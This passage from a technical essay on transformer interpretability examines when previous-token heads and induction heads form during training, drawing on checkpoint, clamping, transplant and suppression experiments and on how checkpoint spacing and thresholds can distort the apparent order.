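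### What the simplified models leave out

The models behind these results simplify the transformer in different ways. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) notes that Bietti and colleagues use frozen random embeddings, Edelman and colleagues leave out feed-forward layers, and Nichani and colleagues keep the residual stream and the attention outputs in separate channels. Each simplification makes the mathematics easier, but it can determine before training which parts still have something to learn.

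The frozen copying matrix affects the order of formation most. In the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues, the first-layer head can copy characters from the beginning and only has to learn where to attend. The minimal model of Edelman and colleagues has copying built into both layers. If P started at zero, M could not learn to match predecessors until P had begun to grow, just as in the two-number model. The downstream output matrix could still learn first, but the downstream match would lose its advantage.

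Some of the findings hold in more realistic networks. When Bietti and colleagues trained all the weights, including the embeddings, and added a nonlinear feed-forward layer and LayerNorm, the recall probes behaved much as before. A version with four heads in each layer was harder to interpret. One first-layer head performed most of the previous-token computation, but several second-layer heads shared the induction behavior, so no single matrix implemented the downstream computation.

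The tasks impose a more serious limit. In both, given the current token and the transition probabilities, the previous token adds no information about the next one. A previous-token head is therefore useful only through the induction circuit. This makes premise (c), that the part has no other use, true by construction for the upstream part. It also means the upstream head's useful gradient has to pass through the downstream head.

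Natural language is different. After "of", the next word is far more likely to be "America" if the word before "of" was "States". Because later layers and the output can read the residual stream directly, information about the previous token can lower the loss without passing through an induction head. The gradient for the previous-token head then has two sources:

dL/dP = (gradient through the induction head) + (gradient through every other route).

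If the second term is large, the upstream head can form before the downstream one does, which may be why previous-token heads appear to form first in language models.

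## What training checkpoints show about previous-token and induction heads

Researchers test whether previous-token heads form first in language models by measuring heads at successive training checkpoints. The idea that the induction circuit forms all at once rests mainly on the best-known of these measurements, by Olsson and colleagues. But their published curves track induction heads, not previous-token heads.

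### An abrupt change in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. The six full-scale models had 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

Two of their measures matter most here. The prefix-matching score is the share of attention that a head gives, on repeated random tokens, to the token that followed the current one last time. The in-context learning score compares predictions late and early in a text:

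score = (loss at the 500th token) − (loss at the 50th token).

A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. Over a stretch of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens it grew to about 0.4, and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, compared with about 1.16 times for a difference of 0.15.

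The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly in the same stretch of training, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes. Olsson and colleagues call this stretch the phase change.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines whether induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning and grades each line of evidence for that claim. The table gives the grades for the three lines that involve measuring or altering models during or after training.

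| Evidence | Small models with attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same window | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| A change of architecture shifts both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | no experiment |

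All three grades concern the link between induction heads and an ability of the whole model, not the link between an induction head and the previous-token head it reads from. The phase change is therefore evidence that induction heads and that ability appeared together, which is a weaker claim than saying that induction heads and previous-token heads appeared together.

Olsson and colleagues also mention an explanation that would make the timing less informative. The phase change might be when a model first learns to combine layers, and several mechanisms that require two layers could then form at the same time. If so, induction heads and in-context learning would share a cause, and induction heads might not produce all of the in-context learning.

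### Previous-token heads in the same data

Olsson and colleagues did score heads for attention to the previous token, and they did so at every checkpoint of every model. However, their main table of results doesn't plot these scores over training. It plots prefix matching and a second quantity that they calculate from the weights. For an induction head and a single earlier head, that quantity is

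s · Σᵢ eᵢ · (M P eᵢ),

where s is the average attention that the earlier head gives to the previous token and the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. The sum is large when the induction head matches each token with a copy of itself that the earlier head has moved forward. With several earlier heads, the researchers add up the contributions.

This quantity includes the previous-token head, but it can't show when that head formed. The product grows eightfold if s rises from 0.1 to 0.8 while the weights M and P stay fixed, or if s stays fixed while the match in the weights becomes eight times as strong, and its curve looks the same in both cases.

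The ablations in the main table don't help either, because they preserve attention patterns. They therefore leave in place a previous-token head's effect on where later heads attend, which is most of what it contributes to the circuit.

Checkpoint spacing also limits what the large models can show. The small models have dozens of checkpoints within the phase change, but in the large models each interval between checkpoints is twice as long as the one before. Step 2,048 corresponds to about 2.15 billion tokens and, in the four smaller full-scale models, step 4,096 corresponds to about 4.3 billion and step 8,192 to about 8.6 billion. Only one of these checkpoints falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so no analysis of them could show which head formed first within that window. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a co-occurrence is less surprising, and so weaker evidence, when there are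 only 15 points in time.

Whether the phase change counts as abrupt also depends on the length of the training run. In the large models it takes up perhaps 1–2% of training, but in the small models a stretch of 2.5 billion tokens would be a quarter of the run, which leaves plenty of time for one head to form well before another.

### A finer record from one small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) published separate curves for previous-token heads and induction heads in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Their language model has two attention layers with eight heads each, no feed-forward layers and about 3 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text, saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used every tenth checkpoint for most of their analysis.

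They divided training into stages without looking at the heads. At each checkpoint they estimated the local learning coefficient, which is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. They placed a boundary wherever the curve of this coefficient went flat, which happened at about steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. They checked what else changed in each stage only after setting these boundaries.

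The table combines their measurements with a date for K-composition from *Embryology of a Language Model*, a later study of the same model by Wang, Baker and colleagues.

| Measure | What it tracks | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram score | prediction from the current token alone | best at about step 900 |
| 3-gram and 4-gram scores | prediction of the last token in common short sequences | large improvement between steps 900 and 6,500 |
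| K-composition | how far the induction head's keys read what the previous-token head writes | gradual rise from about step 2,000, with a change of slope near 8,500 |
| Previous-token score | attention to the preceding token | slight rise before step 6,500, main rise from 6,500 to 17,000 |
| Prefix-matching score | attention to the token after an earlier copy | rise between steps 8,500 and 17,000 |
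| In-context learning score | benefit from a longer context | most of the change between steps 8,500 and 17,000 |

Judging by attention patterns, the previous-token heads started forming before the induction heads. Their scores were still rising while the induction heads formed, so the two formation periods overlapped for a long time.

This order was partly guaranteed, because the induction pattern can't appear before the predecessor information it relies on, while a previous-token head can show its pattern without any other head. Comparing when the two patterns appear is therefore biased toward finding the upstream head first, and it doesn't show which head's weights formed first.

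K-composition comes closer to the weights. In the notation of the attention score, it is

‖MP‖ / (‖M‖ ‖P‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Multiplying either matrix by two leaves the ratio unchanged, so the score tracks whether the two heads use the same directions in the residual stream and not how strong they are. In this model the residual stream has 256 dimensions, and two unrelated matrices would score about 1/√256, or 0.06.

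The rise from step 2,000 means that the two heads began to connect some 6,500 steps before the induction pattern began to strengthen rapidly. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that training laid the foundations of the circuit before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. This fits the induction pattern well but is slightly too strong for all attention patterns, because they also report more previous-token attention in some first-layer heads during the same stage.

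The early rise supports a gradual start to the circuit, but it doesn't show which head changed, so it can't establish which set of weights formed first. The score goes up if M turns toward the directions that P writes in, or if P turns toward the directions that M reads. A high score also doesn't prove that the match is correct, because M could read everything P writes and still pair each token with the wrong one. And the connection may at first have served another purpose, since later heads in this model also read from earlier ones to predict common sequences.

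Wang, Baker and colleagues added another measure, susceptibility, which estimates how a head's weights affect the prediction of a particular token. For tokens that complete a repeated pair, the susceptibilities stayed small until about step 2,000, then changed slowly, and then rapidly from some point before step 10,000. Heads in both layers followed this pattern, so this measure shows no clear gap in timing between the upstream and downstream heads. In their plots, repeated pairs hadn't yet separated from other kinds of token at step 9,000 but clearly had at step 17,500.

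These studies are not independent confirmations, because they mostly describe a single training run. Hoogland and colleagues found the same first four stages in five runs that started from different random weights, and Wang, Baker and colleagues found a similar overall development in four runs. These results make it more likely that the heads would form in the same order in other runs, but both comparisons concern the whole model and don't show how often the previous-token heads formed first.

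### What the heads did before the circuit

In Hoogland and colleagues' model, a previous-token head is often useful outside the induction circuit. The model's vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so words are often split into several tokens, as when "Python" becomes "P", "y", "th", "on". Many tokens could plausibly follow "th", but "on" is much more likely if the token before "th" was "y".

Hoogland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted common n-grams (sequences of n tokens). For each n, they divided the average loss at position n of ordinary text by the average loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-grams. This ratio rises when the model gets better at common n-grams in particular, not just at using context. It rose greatly between steps 900 and 6,500 for n-grams of three and four tokens.

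A one-layer model improved on the same scores, beginning at the same step. It can't form an induction circuit, so whatever produced its improvement must have been useful without one. Hoogland and colleagues say only that previous-token heads may be involved, and the slight rise in previous-token attention at this stage is consistent with that. The timing suggests a connection, but these scores alone don't show which heads produced the improvement.

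Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They studied the same model and examined how much each head's weights mattered for predicting multigrams, which are common sequences of usually three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps between them. To isolate simple multigrams, they generated text with a one-layer model and estimated each head's learning coefficient on that text alone. They found that at step 8,500, the heads that later became previous-token heads were helping to predict simple multigrams. By the end of training, these heads had taken on other roles.

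In this model, the later induction heads also had some other use, which complicates the explanation. Inferring the order of formation requires that the previous-token head had some other use and that the induction head had none. If an earlier use were enough to make a head form early, both heads should have formed early.

The difference probably comes from how much of its earlier behavior each head could reuse. A previous-token head that predicts "on" after "y, th" already attends to the preceding token and copies what it finds there, and the induction circuit needs those two operations from it. An induction head that predicts common sequences may have learned to copy tokens to the output, but predicting those sequences gives it no obvious reason to match the current token with the tokens that preceded earlier ones. If so, the upstream previous-token head had already learned nearly everything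 the circuit needs from it, while the downstream induction head had learned only some. The measurements are consistent with this explanation, but Wang, Hoogland and colleagues didn't test it.

In their study, the multigram heads in the model's two layers also worked separately before they came to depend on each other. Until about step 8,500, the heads in each layer seem to have memorized simple multigrams independently. Then K-composition between the two groups rose in tandem, and the first-layer heads began to forget some of the simple sequences and to pass information forward instead.

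One second-layer head in this group closes brackets. To see whether it relied on the first-layer multigram heads, the researchers disrupted their outputs only where this head reads them:

- With nested brackets, the disruption raised the loss, beginning at about the time when the first-layer heads changed roles.
- With brackets that were not nested, the disruption did harm between steps 8,500 and 17,000 but had little effect by the end of training.

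A knockout in the finished model would show that the bracket head needs the first-layer heads for nested brackets. The checkpoints suggest that both groups of heads were already working when this dependence arose, whereas the sequence inference would conclude that the first-layer heads came first, and the co-emergence inference would date both groups to the same moment. The history in the checkpoints resembles Muller's account of parts that become necessary to each other only after they exist. For simple brackets, the same knockout would miss a dependence that lasted thousands of steps before fading.

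### One sudden drop, several steps

A long plateau followed by a sudden drop in the loss can come from parts that grow together, as in the two-number model, or from parts that grow one after another. Gautam Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task*, traced the sudden appearance of an induction head to parts growing in sequence.

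Reddy trained a small attention-only network to label an item by finding the same item, with its label, earlier in the input. The ability appeared abruptly. To explain why, he built a simplified model of the induction head with three nested logits. A logit is a raw score that the network converts into a proportion, such as a share of attention or a probability, and these logits are nested because the proportion from one feeds into the next. The simplified model learns the three logits in sequence, and progress on one makes the next easier to learn.

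A simple calculation, separate from Reddy's model, shows how a sequence can look like a single event. Suppose that a circuit has three parts and that its performance is the product of their strengths. Each strength follows an S-shaped curve,

strength at step t = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − m)/200)),

where m is the step at which the part reaches half its final strength. Let m be 2,000 for the first part, 4,000 for the second and 6,000 for the third.

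| Step | First part | Second part | Third part | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5,560 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6,440 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Performance climbed from 10% to 90% in about 880 steps, near step 6,000. The first part of the circuit was almost complete by step 3,000 and the second by step 5,000, so the abrupt change in performance shows only when the last part formed.

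The calculation doesn't explain why the parts form in sequence. If the first part brought no benefit until the third had formed, nothing would drive gradient descent to complete the first part early. Reddy explains the sequence by what he calls an intrinsic curriculum, in which partial progress along the chain already produces a learning signal. The output matrix played a similar role in the experiments of Bietti and colleagues, where it prepared the attention matrices.

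Whether the intermediate steps show up in performance depends on the task. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes a transformer that must infer from examples which of three tasks applies. Its accuracy rises in three phases. At first, neither layer uses the context, and the model relies on information memorized in its weights. It then learns to attend to the labels in the context but not to the items they belong to, which raises accuracy to about 75%. In the third phase, another circuit raises it to 100%. The middle phase is visible in the accuracy curve because the labels alone rule out some answers. When a partly formed induction circuit barely improves performance, its stages can occur without visible steps in the curve.

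Abruptness is therefore poor evidence for co-emergence, and researchers have to measure the parts separately.

### How checkpoints and thresholds can change the order

Measuring the two types of head separately can still give the wrong order of formation, because the result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints and on how high a score must be for a head to count as formed.

The training run by Hoogland and colleagues shows that checkpoint spacing can change the order in which heads appear to form. The previous-token scores began their main rise at about step 6,500 and the prefix-matching scores at about step 8,500. If the researchers had saved checkpoints only at steps 100, 200, 400 and so on, doubling each time, they would have seen neither rise at step 6,400 and both well under way at the next checkpoint, step 12,800. The heads would appear to have formed together. If the checkpoints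 had been at powers of two, the one at step 8,192 would have shown the previous-token heads partway through their main rise and the induction heads not yet starting theirs, so the previous-token heads would appear to have formed first.

When both heads first appear at the same checkpoint, either could have formed first, by up to the number of steps since the previous checkpoint. If the interval between checkpoints doubles each time, this uncertainty grows during training. At step 8,192, the previous checkpoint is step 4,096, so the uncertainty is 4,096 steps, or half of all training so far.

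A threshold can even reverse the order. Suppose a previous-token head's score rises steadily from 0 at step 2,000 to 1 at step 10,000, while an induction head's score rises from 0 at step 5,000 to 1 at step 7,000. Suppose also that the researcher has a checkpoint at every step and noise-free measurements.

| Threshold | Previous-token head reaches it | Induction head reaches it | Apparent order |
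|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | step 3,600 | step 5,400 | upstream head first |
| 0.5 | step 6,000 | step 6,000 | both together |
| 0.8 | step 8,400 | step 6,600 | downstream head first |

All three answers come from the same two curves. The last row is possible because the induction head relies on the previous-token head for its pattern but doesn't need a perfect signal from it. At step 6,600 the previous-token head gives 57.5% of its attention to the previous token, and a strong match in the induction head can turn that partial signal into sharply focused attention.

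The example exaggerates a feature of the real data. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the previous-token scores rose over about 10,500 steps and the prefix-matching scores over at most 8,500. Both rises ended at about the same time. With a low threshold, the previous-token heads would count as forming first, but a high threshold would bring the dates closer together and might reverse their order.

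Any choice of threshold is also arbitrary. Olsson and colleagues describe three induction heads in their largest model, with prefix-matching scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94. A cutoff of 0.8 would exclude the first, which is the plainest example because it copies repeated text literally. Setting the cutoff at half of each head's final score avoids that problem, but it can't be done until training is over, and it treats a head with a low final score the same as one with a high final score.

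Noise in the head scores also affects when a head appears to form. Olsson and colleagues averaged each score over 10 examples, while Hoogland and colleagues averaged theirs over 10,000 random sequences. With few examples, a researcher has to set a higher threshold to avoid false detections, which delays the apparent formation date more for a head whose score rises slowly than for one whose score rises quickly.

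Reporting when each score reaches 10%, 50% and 90% of its final value would show whether the order depends on the threshold. It wouldn't remove the bias that comes from measuring the induction head by a pattern it can't produce alone. To remove that bias, a researcher would have to give the induction head artificial information about predecessors at each checkpoint and test whether it finds the right match. The memory recall probes of Bietti and colleagues do this for a simplified transformer on artificial text. The published curves for the language model show when the attention patterns and the overlap between the heads developed, but not when the induction head's weights could first have done the matching.

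## Experiments that fix or suppress one part while the rest is trained

Ablating a head at a checkpoint affects only a copy of the network. Training continues from the intact weights, so the ablation doesn't change the gradients that shape the other heads. Even repeating the ablation at every checkpoint doesn't test whether those gradients depend on that head.

To test whether one part's development causes another's, a researcher has to change the first part during training and let the others learn under the changed conditions. In her essay in The Gradient, Saphra recommends studying checkpoints but adds that causal claims require interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly points out that ablating an induction head in the final model doesn't show that its formation caused the ability to develop.

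### Supplying a part at each checkpoint or throughout training

Singh and colleagues use a method they call clamping. At every training step, they replace one computation with an ideal version of it and train everything else by gradient descent. The method was inspired by optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control the activity of chosen neurons.

They first tried this on a toy model with three vectors, a, b and c, which must match three targets (marked with a star):

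L = ½ Σ (a*ᵢ b*ⱼ c*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²,

where the sum runs over all combinations of entries. With a single number in place of each vector and a target product of 1, the loss becomes ½(1 − abc)², and the first part grows at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc).

Each part now needs both of the others. If all three start at 0.01, the equations give these times, in the same units as in the two-number model:

| Parts held at 1 throughout | Product reaches 10% | Product reaches 90% |
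|---|---|---|
| none | t ≈ 98 | t ≈ 100 |
| any one | t ≈ 3.5 | t ≈ 5.7 |
| any two | t ≈ 0.1 | t ≈ 2.3 |

The plateau in the first row is long because the initial benefit is tiny. Three parts of size ε lower the loss by about ε³, while two lower it by about ε². Singh and colleagues prove that the vector model has the same kind of saddle. In their simulations, holding one vector at its target sped up learning, but the loss curve still had a plateau and a sudden drop. With two vectors held at their targets, the curve was a smooth exponential.

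A progress measure, by contrast, tracks some quantity over the checkpoints of an ordinary run. A researcher tracking a could take each checkpoint, set b and c to 1, and calculate the loss. In the run with nothing held fixed, that loss is still 0.48 at t = 50 and 0.41 at t = 90, then falls almost to zero by t = 100. This curve also has a plateau and a sudden drop, although a can reach 90% in 2.3 units of time when b and c are already in place. Setting b and c to 1 at a checkpoint doesn't undo their earlier weakness, which had slowed the growth of a until then.

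Clamping is therefore the better test of what a part needs in order to learn. The progress measure comes closer to showing the order of formation, because it tracks when the part formed in the original run, without clamping.

Singh and colleagues also compared the two methods on the induction circuit. When they gave each checkpoint of an ordinary run a perfect induction pattern, the loss fell earlier than when they gave it only perfect attention to the previous token. They took this to mean that the network learns copying before the rest of the circuit. But part of that order is guaranteed, because with only previous-token attention supplied, the loss can't fall far until the network can both match and copy.

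### Clamping the induction circuit

In their main experiment, Singh and colleagues supplied different combinations of the circuit's five computations, using Head 3 as the induction head. They split the third computation, reading from the right subspaces, into reading queries and keys, which is part of the match, and reading values, which is part of copying.

| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Loss curve |
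|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| one first-layer head's attention to the previous token | everything else | almost the same |
| the whole previous-token computation | match and copying | phase change lasting about 75,000 sequences |
| copying | previous-token computation and match | small plateau, then a phase change lasting about 50,000 sequences |
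| previous-token computation and copying | match | closer to a smooth exponential |
| previous-token computation and match | copying | smooth exponential |

The study's text gives these durations in iterations, but an appendix indicates that the plots count training sequences, with 32 per batch. The phase change therefore shrank from about 6,250 training steps to about 2,340 when the researchers supplied the previous-token computation.

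The second row matters most for interpreting checkpoints. Researchers usually measure attention to the previous token to judge whether a previous-token head has formed, but supplying that attention pattern from the first step made almost no difference. The induction circuit in this network was therefore not delayed by waiting for the pattern to form. In other networks, a rise in previous-token scores shortly before induction heads appear could also have little effect on their timing, and checkpoints alone wouldn't reveal this.

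Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of those heads normally help the second layer learn to copy. This would fit their finding that first-layer heads contribute to the values in the trained network.

The experiment supplied the whole previous-token computation in two passes. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, where the letters are pictures and the numbers are labels, the second layer first computed its attention from A A 0 B A, where each middle position holds its predecessor. In the second pass, it applied that attention to the original sequence. Keeping the copied information separate from the original makes the task somewhat easier than in an ordinary network, where both share one residual stream. This may explain some of the drop from 200,000 to 75,000 sequences.

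From these results, Singh and colleagues identify three subcircuits whose interaction they believe mainly causes the phase change:

- **Layer 1** attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- **Match** reads the right queries and keys and matches them.
- **Copy** reads the right values and copies them to the output.

Two of the three parts belong to the induction head, and one of them could form early and the other late. The question of whether the induction head formed before the previous-token head may therefore have no single answer.

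A further experiment shows how complete a partner has to be to help. The researchers fixed one induction head's attention at various strengths, where strength is the attention to the correct label minus the attention to the wrong one. A strength of 0.4, for example, means 70% on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one. As they lowered the strength from 1, the smooth exponential slowed. At zero, the head attended equally to both labels, and the usual plateau and phase change returned while the network learned with its other heads.

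At −1, where the head attended only to the wrong label, learning was smooth again. The network copied both labels from the sequence and subtracted the wrong one. Copying evidently needs attention that carries information about the answer, and attention that is always on the wrong label carries as much information as attention that is always on the right one.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tests whether the induction circuit needs help from anything outside it to form. The paper uses 19 numbers to describe a two-layer network, and three of them make up the circuit. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the query with the right label, and the third sends that label to the output. The circuit formed slightly sooner when the other 16 were removed during training, so on this task at least, it did not need temporary help from them.

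### The slowest part depends on the data

Singh and colleagues then varied the task and found that using either more classes of character or more labels delayed the phase change. The delay looked similar in both cases, so they clamped two subcircuits at a time to see which of the others had slowed down.

| Change to the data | Match, learned alone | Copy, learned alone |
|---|---|---|
| more classes of character | slower | about the same |
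| more labels | about the same | much slower |

Telling more characters apart requires more precise matching, and reproducing more labels requires more precise copying. When only the layer 1 subcircuit was supplied, increasing either the number of characters or the number of labels slowed the formation of the rest of the induction head, and the source of the delay could no longer be identified.

The results mostly held across five random starting points, although in some ordinary runs the network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

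If the slowest subcircuit changes with the data, the order of formation might change too. Two networks could have the same finished circuit and give the same knockout results, even though copying developed more slowly in one and matching developed more slowly in the other. But these speeds come from runs where the other subcircuits were perfect from the start. In an ordinary run, a subcircuit that could learn quickly may still be delayed until the others develop.

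### Heads trained alone

Singh and colleagues trained eight networks from the same starting weights, each with a different second-layer head left on and the other seven switched off. Every head learned the task almost perfectly by itself, though more slowly than the eight did together.

Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and also formed first in the full network. After that, the two orders differed. Head 1 formed second in the full network but was sixth fastest of the eight when trained alone. Inferring the order of formation from the separate runs would therefore have placed head 1 much too late.

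Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 3's presence may have helped Head 1 learn sooner. To test this, they trained Head 3 with each of the other heads in turn. Two heads were enough to bring the loss curve close to the full network's, but the pairs still didn't learn in the same order as the heads formed when all were trained together.

The evidence was mixed on whether later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Heads 1 and 5 rarely miscopied the two labels that Head 3 was worst at copying. But Head 2, which was right 75% of the time overall, was right less often on the sequences Head 3 got wrong, so those sequences may simply have been harder.

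### A trained first layer works best with its own network

Clamping an activation supplies an ideal computation. The researchers also tried using the first layer of a trained network instead. They trained three networks from different random seeds, all of which developed several previous-token heads. Then they took the starting weights of one network, inserted a trained first layer, froze it, and trained the second layer from scratch.

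The second layer learned much faster when the trained first layer came from the same seed. All three first layers could attend to the previous token and copy it forward, so the difference must lie in how they wrote it to the residual stream. If the attention score in one network is eₙ · (M P eⱼ₋₁), and another network replaces P with RP, where R rotates the vectors into a different part of the residual stream, then the induction head needs M R⁻¹ instead of M to get the same score. A second layer whose starting weights happen to suit P must change more to work with RP.

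The transplanted first layer may have supplied more than "the upstream part". It came from the same seed, so it had originally trained next to a second layer that started from the same weights the researchers restored. The subspaces it wrote to may already have suited those weights, so the transplant could have passed on some of what the layers learned together. For this reason, Singh and colleagues clamped activations rather than weights in their main experiments.

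### Previous-token information built into the architecture

Changing the architecture can also provide the upstream information. Olsson and colleagues did this with what they call a smeared key. In place of the ordinary key at position j, each head uses

s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

a mixture of the keys for the current and previous positions. The proportion s lies between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own.

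If s is near zero, position 2 in the sequence A B C D A gets the key of the first A. The final A can match that key and attend to position 2. Since the values are not smeared, the head then copies B, so induction now needs only one layer.

Olsson and colleagues predicted that if induction heads were the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys would go through the phase change, and deeper ones might go through it earlier. If induction heads were only one of several major sources, some of the improvement should still come at the original time. With smeared keys, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier. They caution against strong conclusions about large models, where other mechanisms may also contribute.

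The earlier timing suggests that part of ordinary training is spent getting information about the previous token into the keys. A smeared key removes the need both for a previous-token head and for two layers to use the same subspace, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. In the clamping experiments, supplying the attention pattern alone changed almost nothing, and the transplant showed how much the subspace matters. Learning a shared subspace may therefore account for more of the delay than learning the attention pattern, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

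### Suppressing a structure during training

The opposite intervention keeps a part from forming. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with the attention heads in BERT that link grammatically related words. The researchers, who included Saphra, added a term to the loss:

L = (ordinary loss) + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where γ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically connected words. A positive λ penalizes this attention and a negative one rewards it. They measured grammatical ability with pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, counting how often the model preferred the acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over three random seeds after 100,000 steps.

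| Treatment of the structure | Loss | Grammatical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.77 | 74% |
| promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The low grammatical accuracy under lasting suppression is better evidence for a developmental link than an ablation result, because the model had the whole run to adapt and still ended up worse. It does not prove that the ability needs these particular heads, because the penalty discourages attention between related words whatever that attention is for, and so may also block other useful computations. Chen and colleagues also note that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the abilities.

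The effect of suppression depended on how long it lasted. When the penalty was lifted after 3,000 steps, the structure formed earlier than in an ordinary run and rose more sharply. After longer suppression it formed later and more weakly, and when suppression lasted long enough, the sharp rise didn't occur. Without the structure, the model began to learn an alternative strategy at about step 6,000. Lifting the penalty during that transition produced the worst models.

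Brief and long suppression had opposite effects on when the same structure appeared, so testing only one would give a misleading picture of how the structure normally develops. The benefit of brief suppression also faded in longer runs, where the difference in quality was no longer significant.

For induction heads, suppression had a different result. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained language models with a billion parameters. They excluded a token from the loss if it had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the text, since an induction circuit could predict it. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens and removed most of the incentive to copy.

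At step 5,000, an ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A control model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random reached 93.5%, so training on fewer tokens can't explain the drop.

The altered model still learned to infer tasks from examples when the answer wasn't in the text. For example, given two countries with their capitals and then a third country, it had to supply the third capital. On 34 tasks of this type, it averaged 22.1% against the ordinary model's 15.1%, and both began to improve at about the same time. This ability doesn't depend on the sudden growth of induction heads, but its start coincides with that growth in ordinary training, so checkpoints of the ordinary model could not have separated the two.

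Suppression was incomplete. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. In the altered model, one head did, after rising gradually over 1,800 steps. Many of the remaining heads attended to the right token without copying it. Of the ten with the highest matching scores, six lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model. Matching and copying can therefore develop separately in a language model, as the clamping experiments suggested for a small model.

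Şahin and colleagues suspect that matching survived because previous-token heads have other uses, such as assembling words from several tokens, and later heads then exploit the information. They also describe concurrent work in which Wang and Murfet (2026) sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter model by changing how much particular tokens counted in training.

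### Why faster learning doesn't reveal the order

When supplying X makes Y learn faster, Y's learning signal depends on X, but it doesn't follow that X forms before Y in an ordinary run. In the three-number model, holding any one of a, b and c fixed speeds up the other two, so inferring order from these speed-ups would put each number before the other two. When nothing is fixed, all three grow at the same time.

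Real transformers show the same symmetry. In 2024, Singh's group sped up learning of the downstream part by supplying the upstream one, and they later did the reverse. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) used a harder version of the matching task, with 12,800 classes of character. A network trained from scratch with random labels got stuck on a long plateau. When the researchers supplied a trained second layer and output matrix and froze them, the first layer learned its part quickly.

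The frozen weights came from a network trained on characters with permanent labels. By the end of training, it relied mainly on memorized labels, but it had used an induction circuit earlier, and that circuit might have shaped its second layer. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network on data where looking for an earlier copy of the character never helped. Its second layer could still help a new network learn induction, but only if it came from a checkpoint between about 10 and 32 million training sequences.

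The transplant result is relevant to premise (c), that a part has no use outside its circuit. Most of the downstream half formed for another purpose, without an induction circuit present, and could be used in one before it became too specialized. It could therefore have formed first, but the transplant doesn't establish whether it did in an ordinary run.

Suppose that Y takes 200,000 sequences to form in an ordinary run and 75,000 when X is supplied. Those two numbers are consistent with three different histories of the ordinary run. X may have formed first, with Y unable to form until it had. Both may have formed slowly together. Or Y may have finished first, with help from a weak and incomplete X, and would have finished sooner with a strong one.

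Suppression constrains the order somewhat more firmly. If Y never forms while X is blocked, some amount of X has to be present before Y can finish, though that amount can be small. When Chen and colleagues promoted the grammatical structure, the jump in ability came after the structure had started to rise but before it leveled off. They infer that the structure only has to pass some threshold. Y could therefore finish forming before X does, even if Y strictly needs X to develop.

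Şahin and colleagues also tested whether later heads can use information about the previous token before any training. They took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from step 5,000 of the ordinary run and inserted it into the same network at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score among later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, still far below that of a finished induction head, and the inserted output contained other information besides the previous token. But the heads that responded most were among the five strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training, which suggests that some downstream heads are predisposed to their eventual role before any upstream head has formed.

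## When the parts of the finished circuit are not the parts that first did the job

Some heads seem suited to their eventual role before training begins, but many heads that do a job early in training no longer do it at the end. Turnover, in which a function persists but the components that carry it out change, undermines premise (d), that the components doing the job in the final model are the ones that first did it.

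Suppose a downstream head D works only if some upstream head supplies information about each token's predecessor. Head U supplies it at first, and head V takes over later.

| Training step | Heads supplying the information | Downstream head D |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | U | not formed |
| 5,000 | U | working |
| 50,000 | U and V | working |
| 100,000 | V | working |

In the finished network, removing V disables D, and removing U does nothing. The sequence inference would be that V formed before D, but V took up its role 45,000 steps after D started working. The inference is right that the role was filled before D worked, but a different head filled it then.

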